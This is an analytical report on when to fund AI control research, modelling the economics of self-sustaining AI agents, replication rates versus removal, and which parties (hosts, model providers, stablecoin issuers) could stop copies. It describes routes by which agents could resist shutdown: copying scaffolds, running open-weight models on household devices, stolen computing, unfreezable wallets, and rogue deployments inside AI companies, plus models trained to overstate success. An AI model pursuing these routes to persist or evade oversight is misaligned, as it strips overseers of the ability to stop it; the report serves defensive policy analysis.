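# When to fund AI control research: the case for investing before autonomous agents become hard to shut down

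## What control research is and what the timing question asks

AI control research is a branch of AI safety concerned with keeping AI agents from causing serious harm, even if the agents try to cause it. An AI agent is an AI model set up to take many actions in sequence, with tools, towards a goal, rather than answer a question and stop as a chatbot does. For example, an agent that manages a bakery's supplies reads the stock list each evening, compares prices on several websites, places and pays for an order, and writes to the supplier when the flour is late. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, adds that an agent works with little or no human oversight and may hand parts of its job to other agents.

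The timing question is when to fund this research. Some agents may eventually earn enough to cover their own running costs, and these agents may later become very hard to switch off. A funder can start paying for safeguards before either happens, or wait for firmer evidence.

### Control and alignment

Control research differs from the better-known field of alignment research, which aims to give AI systems goals that don't lead them to cause harm. Suppose the owner of the bakery tells the agent to keep costs down, and the agent does so by no longer paying invoices. An alignment researcher would train the model to treat an unpaid bill as a failure whether or not anyone is checking. A control researcher assumes that this training may have failed and adds safeguards: the agent has a spending limit, the owner must approve payments to any new account, a separate program checks the payment record,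 and the owner can block the card at the bank, where the agent has no access.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) funds both kinds of work. AISI's *Our priority research areas* gives applicants two problems: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even when they may attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. The grant programme is called the Alignment Project even though it covers both, and researchers across the field use the labels loosely. Casper and Mindermann use "control" for any monitoring of a finished system, with intervention where needed, which includes much ordinary fault-finding. They treat systems that may work against their overseers as a harder case of control.

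This report uses words like "want" and "try" as shorthand. Casper and Mindermann point out that scientists do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's AI systems have, so most alignment research is in practice about behaviour. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines the capabilities of concern by a system's observable behaviour and its effects, without assuming that the system is conscious.

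Bengio and colleagues also use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They say such a scenario requires a system capable enough to cause it, a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. Alignment research works on the propensity, while control research works mostly on the environment, meaning what the agent can reach, what it has permission to do, and who would notice if it misbehaved. The two therefore back each other up, and few people propose doing only one. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, an analysis of agents that could pay for and prolong their own operation, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) expect strong alignment to make such agents much less likely to drift into crime. But they do not call it a complete safeguard, because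 an agent that must keep earning stays under economic pressure for as long as it runs.

Control broadly consists of watching what agents do, limiting their permissions, and keeping the ability to stop them. Watching can mean logging actions, filtering the model's output, or checking an untrusted model's work with a weaker model that people have reason to trust. Limits on permissions follow an old rule of computer security, that a program should have no more access than its task requires. The off switch has to be somewhere the agent cannot tamper with it. Stopping an agent does not reverse what it has already done, so Casper and Mindermann count the power to undo its actions as part of the same safeguard.

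Much of this exists already. According to the same agenda, developers monitor nearly all of the most advanced AI systems in some way, though with varying rigour. The unfinished work concerns agents capable enough to look for gaps in the monitoring and exploit them, and most of the argument for early funding is about that work. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still described AI control as a nascent field.

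### Weights, scaffolds, copies and tests

An AI agent has two main parts, the model weights and the scaffold. The weights are the large file of trained numbers that makes up the model, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable computers. The scaffold is the software and text files that turn a model into a particular agent. The bakery agent's scaffold would include its instructions, its notes on past orders, and the program that lets it make payments. Two agents with the same weights can behave quite differently because their scaffolds differ.

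Replication means that an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another computer. The copy needs the scaffold and access to a model, either through its own copy of the weights or through a paid connection to a model that a company runs. Replication matters for control because switching off one computer no longer stops the agent. Persistence is a broader term, meaning that an agent or its copies keep running despite attempts to stop them.

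Researchers cannot responsibly release an agent to find out how far it would get, so they run simulated tests, which place the agent in an artificial copy of real services, money and machines. The agent may see a bank balance, a marketplace and computers for rent, but none of these connects to anything outside the laboratory. Most of what anyone knows about replication comes from these tests.

### Who can pay for it

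Governments, AI companies and charities can all fund control research, and all three already fund some AI safety work. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy listed control evaluations as a research area in its *TAIS RFP*, a call for proposals in technical AI safety. In these evaluations, one team plays a hostile AI model and another team's safeguards have to hold. The British government announced an extra £120 million for AISI in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, though AISI's work also includes testing models before release.

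AI companies are the obvious funders of control research, since they have the models, computers and staff. They also have a commercial reason to fund some of it, because a company that makes its agents more reliable and secure sells more of them. No bakery will keep an agent that empties its bank account, and Casper and Mindermann name worries about reliability and security as a leading obstacle to the adoption of agents.

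That reason weakens as the harm gets larger and less likely. If an agent escaped everyone's control, most of the harm would fall on people who had neither built it nor bought it, and a company that had spent heavily on prevention would have protected its rivals for free. Casper and Mindermann observe that some safety advances serve a common interest but bring little competitive advantage. They offer this as a reason to collaborate, since a company gives away little by sharing such work. It also plausibly explains why no single company hurries to pay for it. Competition adds to the problem, and Bengio and colleagues warn that those who deploy AI may come under pressure to invest less in safeguards that are costly or slow to develop. Casper and Mindermann, whose paper has contributors from several leading AI companies, conclude that spending on capabilities still outpaces safety efforts, and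 they call for more public and private funding.

This explains why people who argue for early funding usually address an audience outside the companies. Companies may still pay for some of the research, and a government might not spend the money well.

### The argument for early money

The timing argument rests on two thresholds. An agent is self-sustaining when its expected income covers its running costs without a human sponsor. Agents are hard to shut down when their copies appear at least as fast as defenders remove them. The time between the two is the window. Lead time is the time from a decision to fund research to a safeguard that works in use. With these terms, the argument has five premises:

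1. AI agents may become self-sustaining, and then hard to shut down.
2. The window between the two thresholds may be short.
3. Good safeguards take longer than the window to develop.
4. Control research that people do early stays useful for the agents that come later.
5. Funders cannot rely on warning signs to release money in time.

The conclusion is that funding for control research should start before agents cross the first threshold.

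Simple arithmetic connects the second premise to the third. If funding starts on the day agents become self-sustaining, they become hard to shut down after a window *W*, and the safeguard is ready after a lead time *L*. If *L* is longer than *W*, the safeguard arrives late by *L* − *W*, so a funder who wants it on time has to start at least that long before agents become self-sustaining. With a lead time of four years and a window of one (figures invented for the example), funding has to start three years before the first agent becomes self-sustaining. If the window were ten years, the funder could wait until that point and still have six years to spare.

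The arithmetic alone does not settle when to fund the research, because nobody knows in advance when the first threshold will be reached. A funder who could count on a warning at least *L* − *W* before that date could wait for it before spending. The fifth premise is that no such reliable warning exists, or that budgets would move too slowly after it came. The fourth premise is that the results of early research will carry over to later agents. Otherwise an early start is worth nothing, and a safeguard designed around how this year's agents behave might be useless against agents three years later.

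The first premise is only about what may happen, which is enough for the argument if the harm would be serious enough. The argument also doesn't require agents to develop their own goals. Qu and colleagues consider only agents that pursue goals their developers gave them, such as lasting revenue, and that continue after the developer has lost interest or disappeared. Casper and Mindermann also warn that people could deliberately cause a loss of control by releasing highly autonomous agents. They cite two projects, Conway and Moltbook, as early signs. In their view, these projects show existing agents reaching a high degree of autonomy and even earning money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running.

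Others have made the general case for acting before there is proof. Qu and colleagues call for proactive rather than reactive analysis of such agents, which would require researchers' attention more than funding. Bengio and colleagues, who make no policy recommendations, judge that managing loss of control could require substantial advance preparation despite the uncertainty. They also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The five premises amount to a claim that, for control research, waiting is the worse mistake.

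### Accepting the danger and rejecting the conclusion

Some people think the worry is far-fetched, and Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. But someone who takes the danger seriously could still reject the conclusion. The five premises are about when to fund control research, and they assume that it reduces the danger enough to justify the money. All five could be true even if the same money would do more good elsewhere.

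*The Case Against AI Control Research* argues that control research mostly targets a fairly small part of the total risk from AI. It divides the future into an early stage, with AI already powerful enough to transform society, and a later stage with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at any intellectual task. Control research is mostly aimed at early-stage models that scheme against their overseers. On this view, most of the remaining risk comes from building superintelligence before anyone has solved the technical problems of alignment. If so, starting control research sooner would do little to reduce the total risk.

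A milder disagreement is about how to divide people between alignment and control. In the discussion of *i think alignment work is more promising than control work*, one participant would give alignment perhaps three or four times as many people as control, while another figure discussed was eight times. Part of the reason is that AI companies already support nearer-term alignment work, for a mixture of safety and competitive motives, which makes it cheaper to get people to do it. But outside money achieves less where companies would have done the work anyway, a point also raised in the discussion. A funder who gives that point enough weight might end up favouring control.

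In *Superintelligent AI*, the campaign group ControlAI calls for a ban on developing superintelligent AI, arguing that leading experts rank the risk of extinction with that of nuclear war. Someone who holds this view may see better safeguards as irrelevant, or as an excuse to keep building. Casper and Mindermann do want more research, but they caution that methods for overseeing very capable AI could also help developers push capabilities beyond what people can reliably monitor. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so a government with a limited budget might reasonably spend first on getting companies to use the safeguards they already have.

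## When an AI agent can pay its own way

The first threshold in the timing argument, where an agent becomes self-sustaining, is a matter of bookkeeping. Qu and colleagues divide the running costs that its income has to cover into five parts:

*expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + cloud computing + transaction fees + failed attempts*

Both sides cover the same period, such as a day or a week. Model use is what the agent pays for each call to the AI model. Tools are outside software and services, cloud computing is rented machines and storage, and transaction fees are the cost of moving money, which for Qu and colleagues means cryptocurrency. The last item is money wasted on work that went wrong. Revenue is an average over good and bad luck, so an agent that covers its costs in one lucky week is not necessarily self-sustaining.

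Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence:

1. Tool-assisted agents carry out long tasks, but a person supplies the accounts, computers and money. That person can end the agent by closing the program or cancelling its access.
2. Economically self-sustained agents hold and spend their own funds and meet the break-even condition above.
3. Replication-persistent agents can also set up new copies faster than anyone takes them down.
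4. Fully self-sovereign agents can also revise their own strategies, tools and code when markets or rules change.

The first threshold is the start of level 2. An agent at that level is still easy to stop, because it runs on a particular computer or through an account that somebody registered. Shutting down that computer or account stops the agent, however much money it has. But unlike most software, it no longer stops by default when people stop paying for it, because it covers its own costs.

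### Breaking even and staying solvent

Suppose an agent starts with $50 and builds small websites for $40 each. Each site costs the agent $30 to build, whether or not it works. If every client pays, the agent gains $10 a job. If clients pay only for sites that work, the agent breaks even when 75% of its sites work, because its average income per job is then $30. At a 70% success rate it loses $2 a job on average, and at 90% it gains $6.

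An agent that breaks even on average can still go bankrupt. If this one fails at its first job, it has $20 left and cannot afford a second. At a success rate of exactly 75%, with each job independent of the last, its balance fluctuates with no upward trend and is certain to fall below $30 eventually, leaving too little for another job. At 90%, the chance of ever going broke is about 18%. Starting with $200 instead of $50 cuts that to less than one in a thousand. To last, an agent therefore needs a profit margin and some savings, and a small gift of money at the start can greatly improve its chances.

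### Why reliability matters more than cheap computing

The example assumed a success rate, but in practice the rate depends on how long the job is. The usual measure comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. This length indicates how difficult the task is, and the agent usually finishes several times faster than the expert would.

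A simple cost model turns a time horizon into a profit or a loss. Suppose an agent makes 80 calls to its model for each hour of human work it replaces. At $0.22 a call, that costs $17.60 an hour. A skilled person doing the same work costs $150 an hour, and no client will pay an agent more than that. The agent can break even on a job if it succeeds at least about 12% of the time (17.60 divided by 150). This is far below the 75% in the website example because the margin on skilled work is much wider.

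The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task. An agent with a time horizon of *T* hours would then complete a task of *t* hours with probability 0.5^(*t*/*T*). Five hours was a reasonable value for *T* in early 2026. With that value, the agent would complete an 8-hour task 33% of the time, so it would need three attempts on average and spend about $427, compared with $1,200 for a human. Doubling the task to 16 hours would cut the success rate to 11%. The agent would then need about nine attempts and spend $2,588, which is more than the $2,400 a human would cost.

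In this model the two costs cross at about 15.5 hours. Halving the price of computing moves the crossing point to 20.5 hours, because the agent can then afford to succeed half as often. Doubling the time horizon moves it to 31 hours, the same effect as making computing 88% cheaper. Reliability matters more because it determines the number of attempts needed, which grows exponentially with the length of the task, while price only multiplies the cost of each attempt.

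Assuming constant risk may be too pessimistic. Gus Hamilton reanalysed the same data and found that a declining risk fits about as well. Under this model, an agent that gets through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail in each further hour. The formula becomes 0.5^((*t*/*T*)^*k*), where *k* = 1 gives constant risk and lower values give a faster decline. Hamilton estimated *k* at roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for humans, who learn a job as they do it. With *k* at 0.7, the 16-hour task costs the agent $1,346 instead of $2,588, and the crossing point moves from 15.5 to 25 hours. Cheaper computing also helps more than it does under constant risk. Halving its price extends the crossing point to 37 hours, though doubling the time horizon still extends it further, to 50.

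### The same model with late-2026 time horizons

The five-hour input was soon out of date. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalled predicting in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours near the top of her range. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after the five-hour model. METR published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

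If a working week means a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, the model gives these costs per successful job, before anyone checks the work:

| Length of job for a human | Human cost | Agent, 5-hour horizon, constant risk | Agent, 5-hour horizon, declining risk | Agent, 40-hour horizon, constant risk | Agent, 40-hour horizon, declining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $1,200 | $427 | $369 | $162 | $176 |
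| 16 hours | $2,400 | $2,588 | $1,346 | $372 | $406 |
| 24 hours | $3,600 | $11,767 | $3,375 | $640 | $686 |
| 40 hours | $6,000 | $180,000 | $13,744 | $1,408 | $1,408 |
| 80 hours | $12,000 | $92 million | $176,000 | $5,632 | $4,341 |

The crossing point is now about 124 hours with constant risk and 200 with declining risk. A more capable model may cost more to run, but even at $0.50 a call the crossing points are 76 and 101 hours. For clean, checkable work of up to a week, computing costs no longer prevent an agent from paying for itself.

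These numbers are less certain than they look. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, and Cotra noted that the statistical range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The new tasks are longer, but Faisal reports that their human completion times are mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the earlier data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size in the new figure would put the constant-risk crossing point anywhere from 54 to 284 hours.

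The cost model also assumes that an agent that fails a task can try again with the same odds of success. METR's results for an agent running GPT-5 don't fit this assumption. On tasks close to its time horizon, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a task it always fails only wastes money. An agent that could recognise the tasks it always completes, and accept only those, would earn far more than its average success rate suggests. Choosing work well may matter as much to a self-sustaining agent as doing it well, and the time horizon does not measure how well an agent chooses.

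### Paid work is messier than test tasks

The tasks behind these figures have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Most paid work has neither, and METR says its tasks are much cleaner than real economically valuable labour. The November update added some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have made some progress on the design task, where the best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was borderline. A year earlier, every model clearly fell short.

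Figures from inside the AI companies show a much wider gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's results with data that OpenAI and Google published on research tasks their own staff gave to AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's real one and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the real horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. These tasks are harder than building a website for a florist. Still, if its work were equally messy, an agent with thin margins, like the one that needed a 75% success rate, could not support itself on jobs much longer than 9 to 16 minutes. An agent with the wide margins of the cost model could take longer jobs and absorb the failures.

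The newest models have also fallen short when employers tried them on their own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. An agent could break even without meeting that standard, since many human freelancers earn a living even though Epoch would never hire them.

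The cost model also left out checking, which messy work needs. If a person spends a fifth of the task's length reviewing each attempt, at $150 an hour, the review costs $30 for every hour of the task, well above the $17.60 for computing. With a 40-hour horizon and constant risk, the crossing point then falls from 124 hours to 66. An agent without a sponsor has no supervisor to review its work, so its clients must do it, and they will pay less as a result. The agent could hire a second AI model as a checker, but the two may miss the same errors. If half its jobs are good and the checker catches 45% of the bad ones, more than a third of what clients receive is still bad. Self-sustaining agents are therefore most likely to appear first in work that a computer can check cheaply, such as code that comes with tests.

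### What agents have earned so far

The best-known test of AI on freelance work is the Remote Labor Index, published by Mazeika and colleagues in 2025. They gave agents complete projects of the kind clients post on the freelancing site Upwork, including 3D animation, game development and architectural design. Qu and colleagues cite a success rate of 2.5% for Manus, one of the leading agents at the time. Models have improved so much since then that this result is weak evidence of what agents could earn now.

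Even if the low average success rate is taken at face value, an agent could still break even. A $600 project with a 2.5% chance of payment is worth $15 on average, so an agent that spends less than $15 on each attempt makes a profit on average, at least until bad reviews from the other clients make it harder to find work. It could also take only the kinds of projects it does well and avoid others, such as architecture. The 2.5% result showed that agents could not yet replace freelancers in general, but an agent can support itself without being able to do that.

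Qu and colleagues also mention an agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about ten cents a post, so at $0.22 for each call to a model, even one call per post would have lost money. But MiniMax M2.5, a cheap model they mention, reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 for a week without a break. At that price, $200 a week would leave $32 for tools, hosting, fees and mistakes. Whether the same revenue covers an agent's costs can therefore depend on which model it uses. Qu and colleagues complain that benchmarks rarely measure revenue and cost together, which makes it hard to say whether any given agent is self-sustaining.

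A trial in which an agent runs a shop comes closer to meeting the definition, because a shop has sales and bills. But the accounts have to include the cost of running the model and the wages of anyone who stocks the shelves or fixes the agent's mistakes. Otherwise the trial only measures how well a subsidised agent runs a shop. Projects such as Automaton aim to build agents that fund themselves. Together with the Conway project that Casper and Mindermann cited, they show that people want to build these agents and that the agents bring in some money. To show that the first threshold has been crossed, someone would have to publish full accounts covering months of operation, including the cost of all human help.

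Running a business also involves finding clients, arranging payment and building a reputation. Suppose this would take a person a month, or 160 hours. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would succeed in one attempt about 6% of the time if its risk of failure stayed constant, and 16% if the risk declined as it worked. Qu and colleagues see such long projects as the main technical obstacle, because small early errors compound. This obstacle disappears if a human founder sets up the business and then walks away, which several of the people who experiment with such agents would presumably be glad to do.

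Competition is a more lasting obstacle. The cost model assumes that agents can charge what humans charge, but if one agent can do a job cheaply, so can many others. They would bid the price down towards the cost of computing, shrinking the margin that made the first agent viable. Demand might grow at lower prices, and agents that find a niche could still do well. But the first self-sustaining agent would not prove that a large population could support itself the same way.

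### Donations, free hosting, credit cards and theft

The definition excludes human sponsors, but it isn't always obvious who counts as one. An agent funded by donations can meet the break-even condition without selling anything. If one donor pays all its bills, that donor is effectively a sponsor and can end the agent by stopping. Donations of a dollar each from thousands of strangers work like any other income, because no single donor can end the agent by withdrawing. Qu and colleagues' definition is consistent with this distinction, since it requires only that the agent have no *fixed* human sponsor.

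Free hosting lowers an agent's costs, so an agent that earns $5 a week and pays nothing for its computer satisfies the inequality, even though it depends on the host. It makes sense to count the free hosting as a cost at its market price. The agent is then self-sustaining only if it could afford to rent a machine elsewhere if the offer ended.

An agent that pays with its owner's credit card is at level 1, even if it earns the owner ten times what it spends, because the owner can cancel the card. But an owner who is making money has good reason not to, so a very profitable agent may keep running for years without crossing the threshold. Qu and colleagues describe two arrangements between this and a fully independent wallet: a shared wallet, from which the developer can withdraw the money, and a split wallet, in which the agent keeps what it needs and passes part of its surplus to the developer.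 They expect both to appear before fully independent wallets, because developers profit from them. If the developer turned against the agent, an agent with a split wallet could still pay its bills from its own part, but one that depended on a shared wallet could not.

Stolen computing is the hardest case for the definition. An agent running on someone else's machine without permission pays nothing for it, so it could meet the break-even condition with no income. The victim is paying, but nobody would call the victim a sponsor, and the victim cannot withdraw support before noticing the theft. It is clearer to describe such an agent as bypassing the first threshold than as crossing it. A funder who watches only for agents with enough money to cover their costs would miss it.

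## When an AI agent becomes hard to shut down

However much an agent earns, it stops if it runs on one computer and somebody switches that computer off. To survive this, it needs copies on other computers, and it needs them faster than anyone can remove them. Qu and colleagues put this at the third of their four levels and give a condition for it:

*new copies per day > copies removed per day*

An AI agent is hard to shut down, in the sense that no single company or government can easily end it by acting alone, if it gains working copies faster than it loses them. A copy that runs out of money on its first morning doesn't count. If gains and losses are exactly equal, the population stays level on average, but chance ups and downs eventually wipe it out, which could take years if the population is large. Whether gains exceed losses depends on the defenders as much as on the agent, so the same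 agent could be hard to shut down while nobody is looking for it and easy to shut down a year later.

### A race between two rates

Suppose ten copies of an agent are running. Each day they create 10% more copies, while defenders remove 12%. The population shrinks by 2% a day, halves about every 35 days and almost certainly dies out within a year. If the copies instead create 14% more each day and removals stay at 12%, the population doubles about every 35 days and reaches about 13,800 copies after a year.

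A small change in either rate therefore reverses the outcome. If defenders remove 12% of copies a day, a copy lasts about eight days on average. To stop the growth in the second case, they would have to cut that to about seven days. At about six days, the population would again shrink by 2% a day. The agent could die out or reach 13,800 copies depending on how quickly a few companies answer defenders' complaints.

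Luck also matters while there are few copies. If copies appear at a rate of 14% and disappear at a rate of 12%, each independently, the chance that the population dies out is about 86% starting from one copy, 21% from ten, and practically zero from a hundred. Early action can therefore stop an agent that would be very hard to stop later, even if it never gets better at copying itself.

The example assumes that defenders remove a fixed share of the copies. If they can remove at most 50 copies a day, an agent that adds 14% a day will add copies faster than they can remove them once it has more than about 357. But a larger population is easier to notice, because it uses more computing power and probably leaves more victims, so defenders might remove a larger share as it grows. Nobody has observed such a population, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

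In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, consider a replicator built on small models that spreads across household devices. They expect the number of copies to double in a matter of days, which they call slow. If it doubled every three days, ten copies would grow to more than 10,000 in a month, compared with nearly a year in the example above. If nobody was removing copies at first, defenders would then have to remove each copy within about four days, on average, to keep the number level.

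### Copying the weights or copying the scaffold

How fast an agent can copy itself depends on what it has to copy. The weights (the trained numbers) of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about a terabyte. A slow home connection that uploads ten megabits a second would need about nine days to send them. A scaffold is much smaller. In OpenClaw, a popular free framework for running agents, the text files that define an individual agent total about 50 kilobytes. Even with a long history of notes, they might reach a megabyte, which the same connection would send in about a second.

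AI companies guard the weights of their best models, but a scaffold is ordinary text, and the framework that runs it is free to download. Current models can already do the technical part of copying a scaffold. If the bakery opened a second branch, its agent might, at the owner's request, rent a small server on the owner's account and start a copy there. This isn't alarming, because the owner can cancel both servers. Copying becomes a control problem when nobody who can cancel the servers is paying attention, or when the person who can cancel them wants the copies to spread.

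A copied scaffold usually has to call a model that a company runs, and somebody has to pay for the calls. Although agents that copy only their scaffold can multiply easily, they are therefore easy to cut off. An agent that copied its own weights would no longer need the company, but it would need much more powerful computers. It would also be more dangerous, since a model that could steal its own guarded weights would probably be capable of other harmful acts. Scaffold copying is therefore likely to become a practical problem first and to do less damage.

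Open-weight models weaken this distinction because anyone may download their weights, so there is nothing to steal. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, explains that the largest models still have to run in data centres, where their developers can monitor them and switch them off. Smaller models do not need data centres. Nolan reports that Anthropic's researchers split an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, and it ran slowly on roughly $800 of hardware. An agent that used such a model would not depend on a model company or a hosting firm. But it would be less capable than one that called a leading model, and in Anthropic's tests the small models could not yet complete the whole process of spreading.

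### Who could stop the copies

An agent needs a computer, a model and usually some money, and each of these gives somebody a chance to stop it. But they have to notice it first, and an agent that does nothing flagrantly illegal looks to a hosting firm like any other small web application that calls a language model.

**Hosting firms** can shut down the server an agent runs on, which works well if the agent is visible on the open web and rents from an ordinary company. They could prepare by learning to spot servers that call AI models constantly and show other signs of trouble. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in how software rents new machines, and adding checks that a human is involved. Hosting firms lose much of their power when copies of the agent are spread across several firms and countries, and they have no control over a copy running on a television box in someone's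 home.

Qu and colleagues conclude that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". That seems too pessimistic, because by their own condition the agent eventually ceases to exist if hosts and others together remove copies faster than new ones appear. Even slower removal would leave fewer copies, which would presumably do less harm.

**Model providers** are better placed to stop agents that copy only their scaffold, because a provider can cut off every copy that calls its model. But it would have to tell harmful agents from the many legitimate ones, and an agent can switch to another provider. While only a few companies offer models good enough to run an agent for weeks, those companies could still do a lot to stop such agents by acting together. Each release of a capable open-weight model permanently reduces their ability to do so, because nobody can recall weights that thousands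 of people have downloaded. Scientific American reports that researchers have already built an AI worm, a program that spreads between devices by itself, without using proprietary models from companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who was not involved, called the work a "wake-up call" and urged researchers to develop countermeasures quickly.

**Payment services** can cancel a card or close an account, but cryptocurrency is harder to cut off. Whoever holds the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money in it, and Qu and colleagues note that nobody can disable such a wallet through the currency's own system. But the agent also needs a currency that suppliers accept. According to Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, new systems for payments by software overwhelmingly use stablecoins, which are tokens tied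 to the US dollar. A handful of companies issue most of them, and two of the main ones, Circle and Tether, can freeze tokens and do so when sanctions require it. An agent that keeps its savings in these stablecoins is therefore easier to stop than its control of the wallet suggests.

The law lags behind the technology. Allen and colleagues explain that financial regulation mostly applies where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. An agent that earns cryptocurrency and spends it directly on services may never reach that point. If no human directs its payments, it is also unclear whom the authorities should treat as the operator. Qu and colleagues propose attaching legal duties to the agent's funds, so that a court could freeze or seize the money, and keeping some liability for the people who launched the agent or profit from it. None of these measures helps against copies that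 run on stolen computing power and need no money.

**People who find flaws in the agent's software** can sometimes disable many copies at once, because the copies usually share the same bugs. OpenClaw had many security holes in its first months, but its developers fixed them quickly, which makes this way of disabling agents less dependable. An agent that rewrites its own code could also fix the holes itself, or its copies could become different enough that no single flaw affects them all.

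Since all these groups act on the same population, their efforts roughly add up. Suppose hosting firms remove 5% of the copies a day, model providers 4% and payment services 3%. Together they remove 12%, enough to shrink a population that adds 10% a day. If the copies then move to a currency that payment services cannot freeze, removals fall to 9% and the population doubles about every 70 days. No single group has to be good at stopping agents, but losing even the least effective one can let the population grow. A blockade by any one group would also work, since every copy needs a computer and a model. It would have to be nearly complete, though, because the copies could move to a single large hosting firm that ignored complaints.

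*The Law of Stop* (2026) provides some evidence on how often people stop a harmful AI system when they could. It counts the recorded AI incidents in which somebody stopped the system in some way: 17.6% for systems that do not act by themselves, 22.9% for assistants and 31.7% for autonomous systems. The gap widens after adjusting for the type of harm. The higher rate for autonomous systems is encouraging, but the study found no stop in more than two-thirds of those incidents. Most of the autonomous cases involved physical safety, and an agent with copies in several countries would be harder to stop than a machine such as a driverless taxi, which has a known owner and can only be in one place.

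### What METR concluded in 2024, and a newer warning

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, found no decisive barrier to AI agents multiplying on a large scale outside human control. However, the researchers disagreed about how much the threat mattered, and METR gave it lower priority than other risks.

People could agree on the barriers and still disagree on the importance. Some AI safety researchers argue that a larger population of agents is easier to detect, and that stopping it from paying for computing should be fairly easy. Others reply that specialised chips are widely scattered and that governments have rarely managed to eliminate hacker networks or insurgent groups entirely, even with great effort. But one researcher who makes that reply also expects the world to shut rogue agents out of most of the chip supply.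 On that view, agents might be very hard to eliminate and still remain too few and too poor to threaten a government. An agent inside an AI company, with authorised access to the company's computers, could be the greater danger.

METR's later work fits that ordering. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes plans to assess the near-term risk from loss of control across the industry, find better predictors of the capabilities that could lead to it, and measure how well automated monitors work. METR has also studied "rogue deployments" inside AI companies, in which AI agents run without authorisation on the companies' own machines. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, discussing that study, explains that companies train models to be very aggressive about convincing people that they have solved a problem, and that more computing power can help with that. His explanation of why agents would do this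 doesn't depend on a wish to survive. Defenders have an advantage because the company owns every computer involved, but they still have to notice the rogue deployment.

Specialists in cryptocurrency have sounded more worried than METR did. The survey by Allen and colleagues, from the multi-university Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), warns of "unstoppable autonomous agents", which somebody might deploy on purpose or which might begin as an ordinary service and escape. Ari Juels, one of the survey's editors, had co-written a paper on a related concern a year earlier. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) argued that agents with cryptocurrency and smart contracts, which are programs that move money automatically, could cause harm in new ways, and called for technical research to prevent it.

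The particular worry is decentralised platforms, which have no operator to suspend an agent or reverse a fraudulent payment, as an ordinary platform does. Allen and colleagues suggest spending caps, limits on how fast an agent can make payments, and "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent when its spending looks abnormal. These would help with an agent that goes wrong by accident, but would do little about one designed to be unstoppable unless the infrastructure imposed them on everyone. The survey leaves open how to reliably detect and shut down such agents, and treats working out which threats are realistic as a task for research. "Unstoppable" also overstates the evidence, since the same survey describes stablecoin companies freezing funds.

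### Worms, botnets and Emotet

A sceptic can accept everything so far and still not be very worried. Computer worms have copied themselves across the internet for decades, as have the programs behind botnets, which are networks of infected computers that a criminal controls. Many were hard to shut down, and societies have lived with them.

The history partly supports the sceptic. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports that individual hackers regularly launched worms between 1998 and 2005 that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security has since made this much harder, and recent major attacks have come from states. Defenders brought the copying rate down without finding and punishing every hacker.

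Worms have caused expensive damage, though. Halstead and Righetti estimate that in 2017 WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. They think modest changes to the code could have raised the cost to around $100 billion in the worst case. WannaCry stopped after seven hours only because it contained an accidental kill switch.

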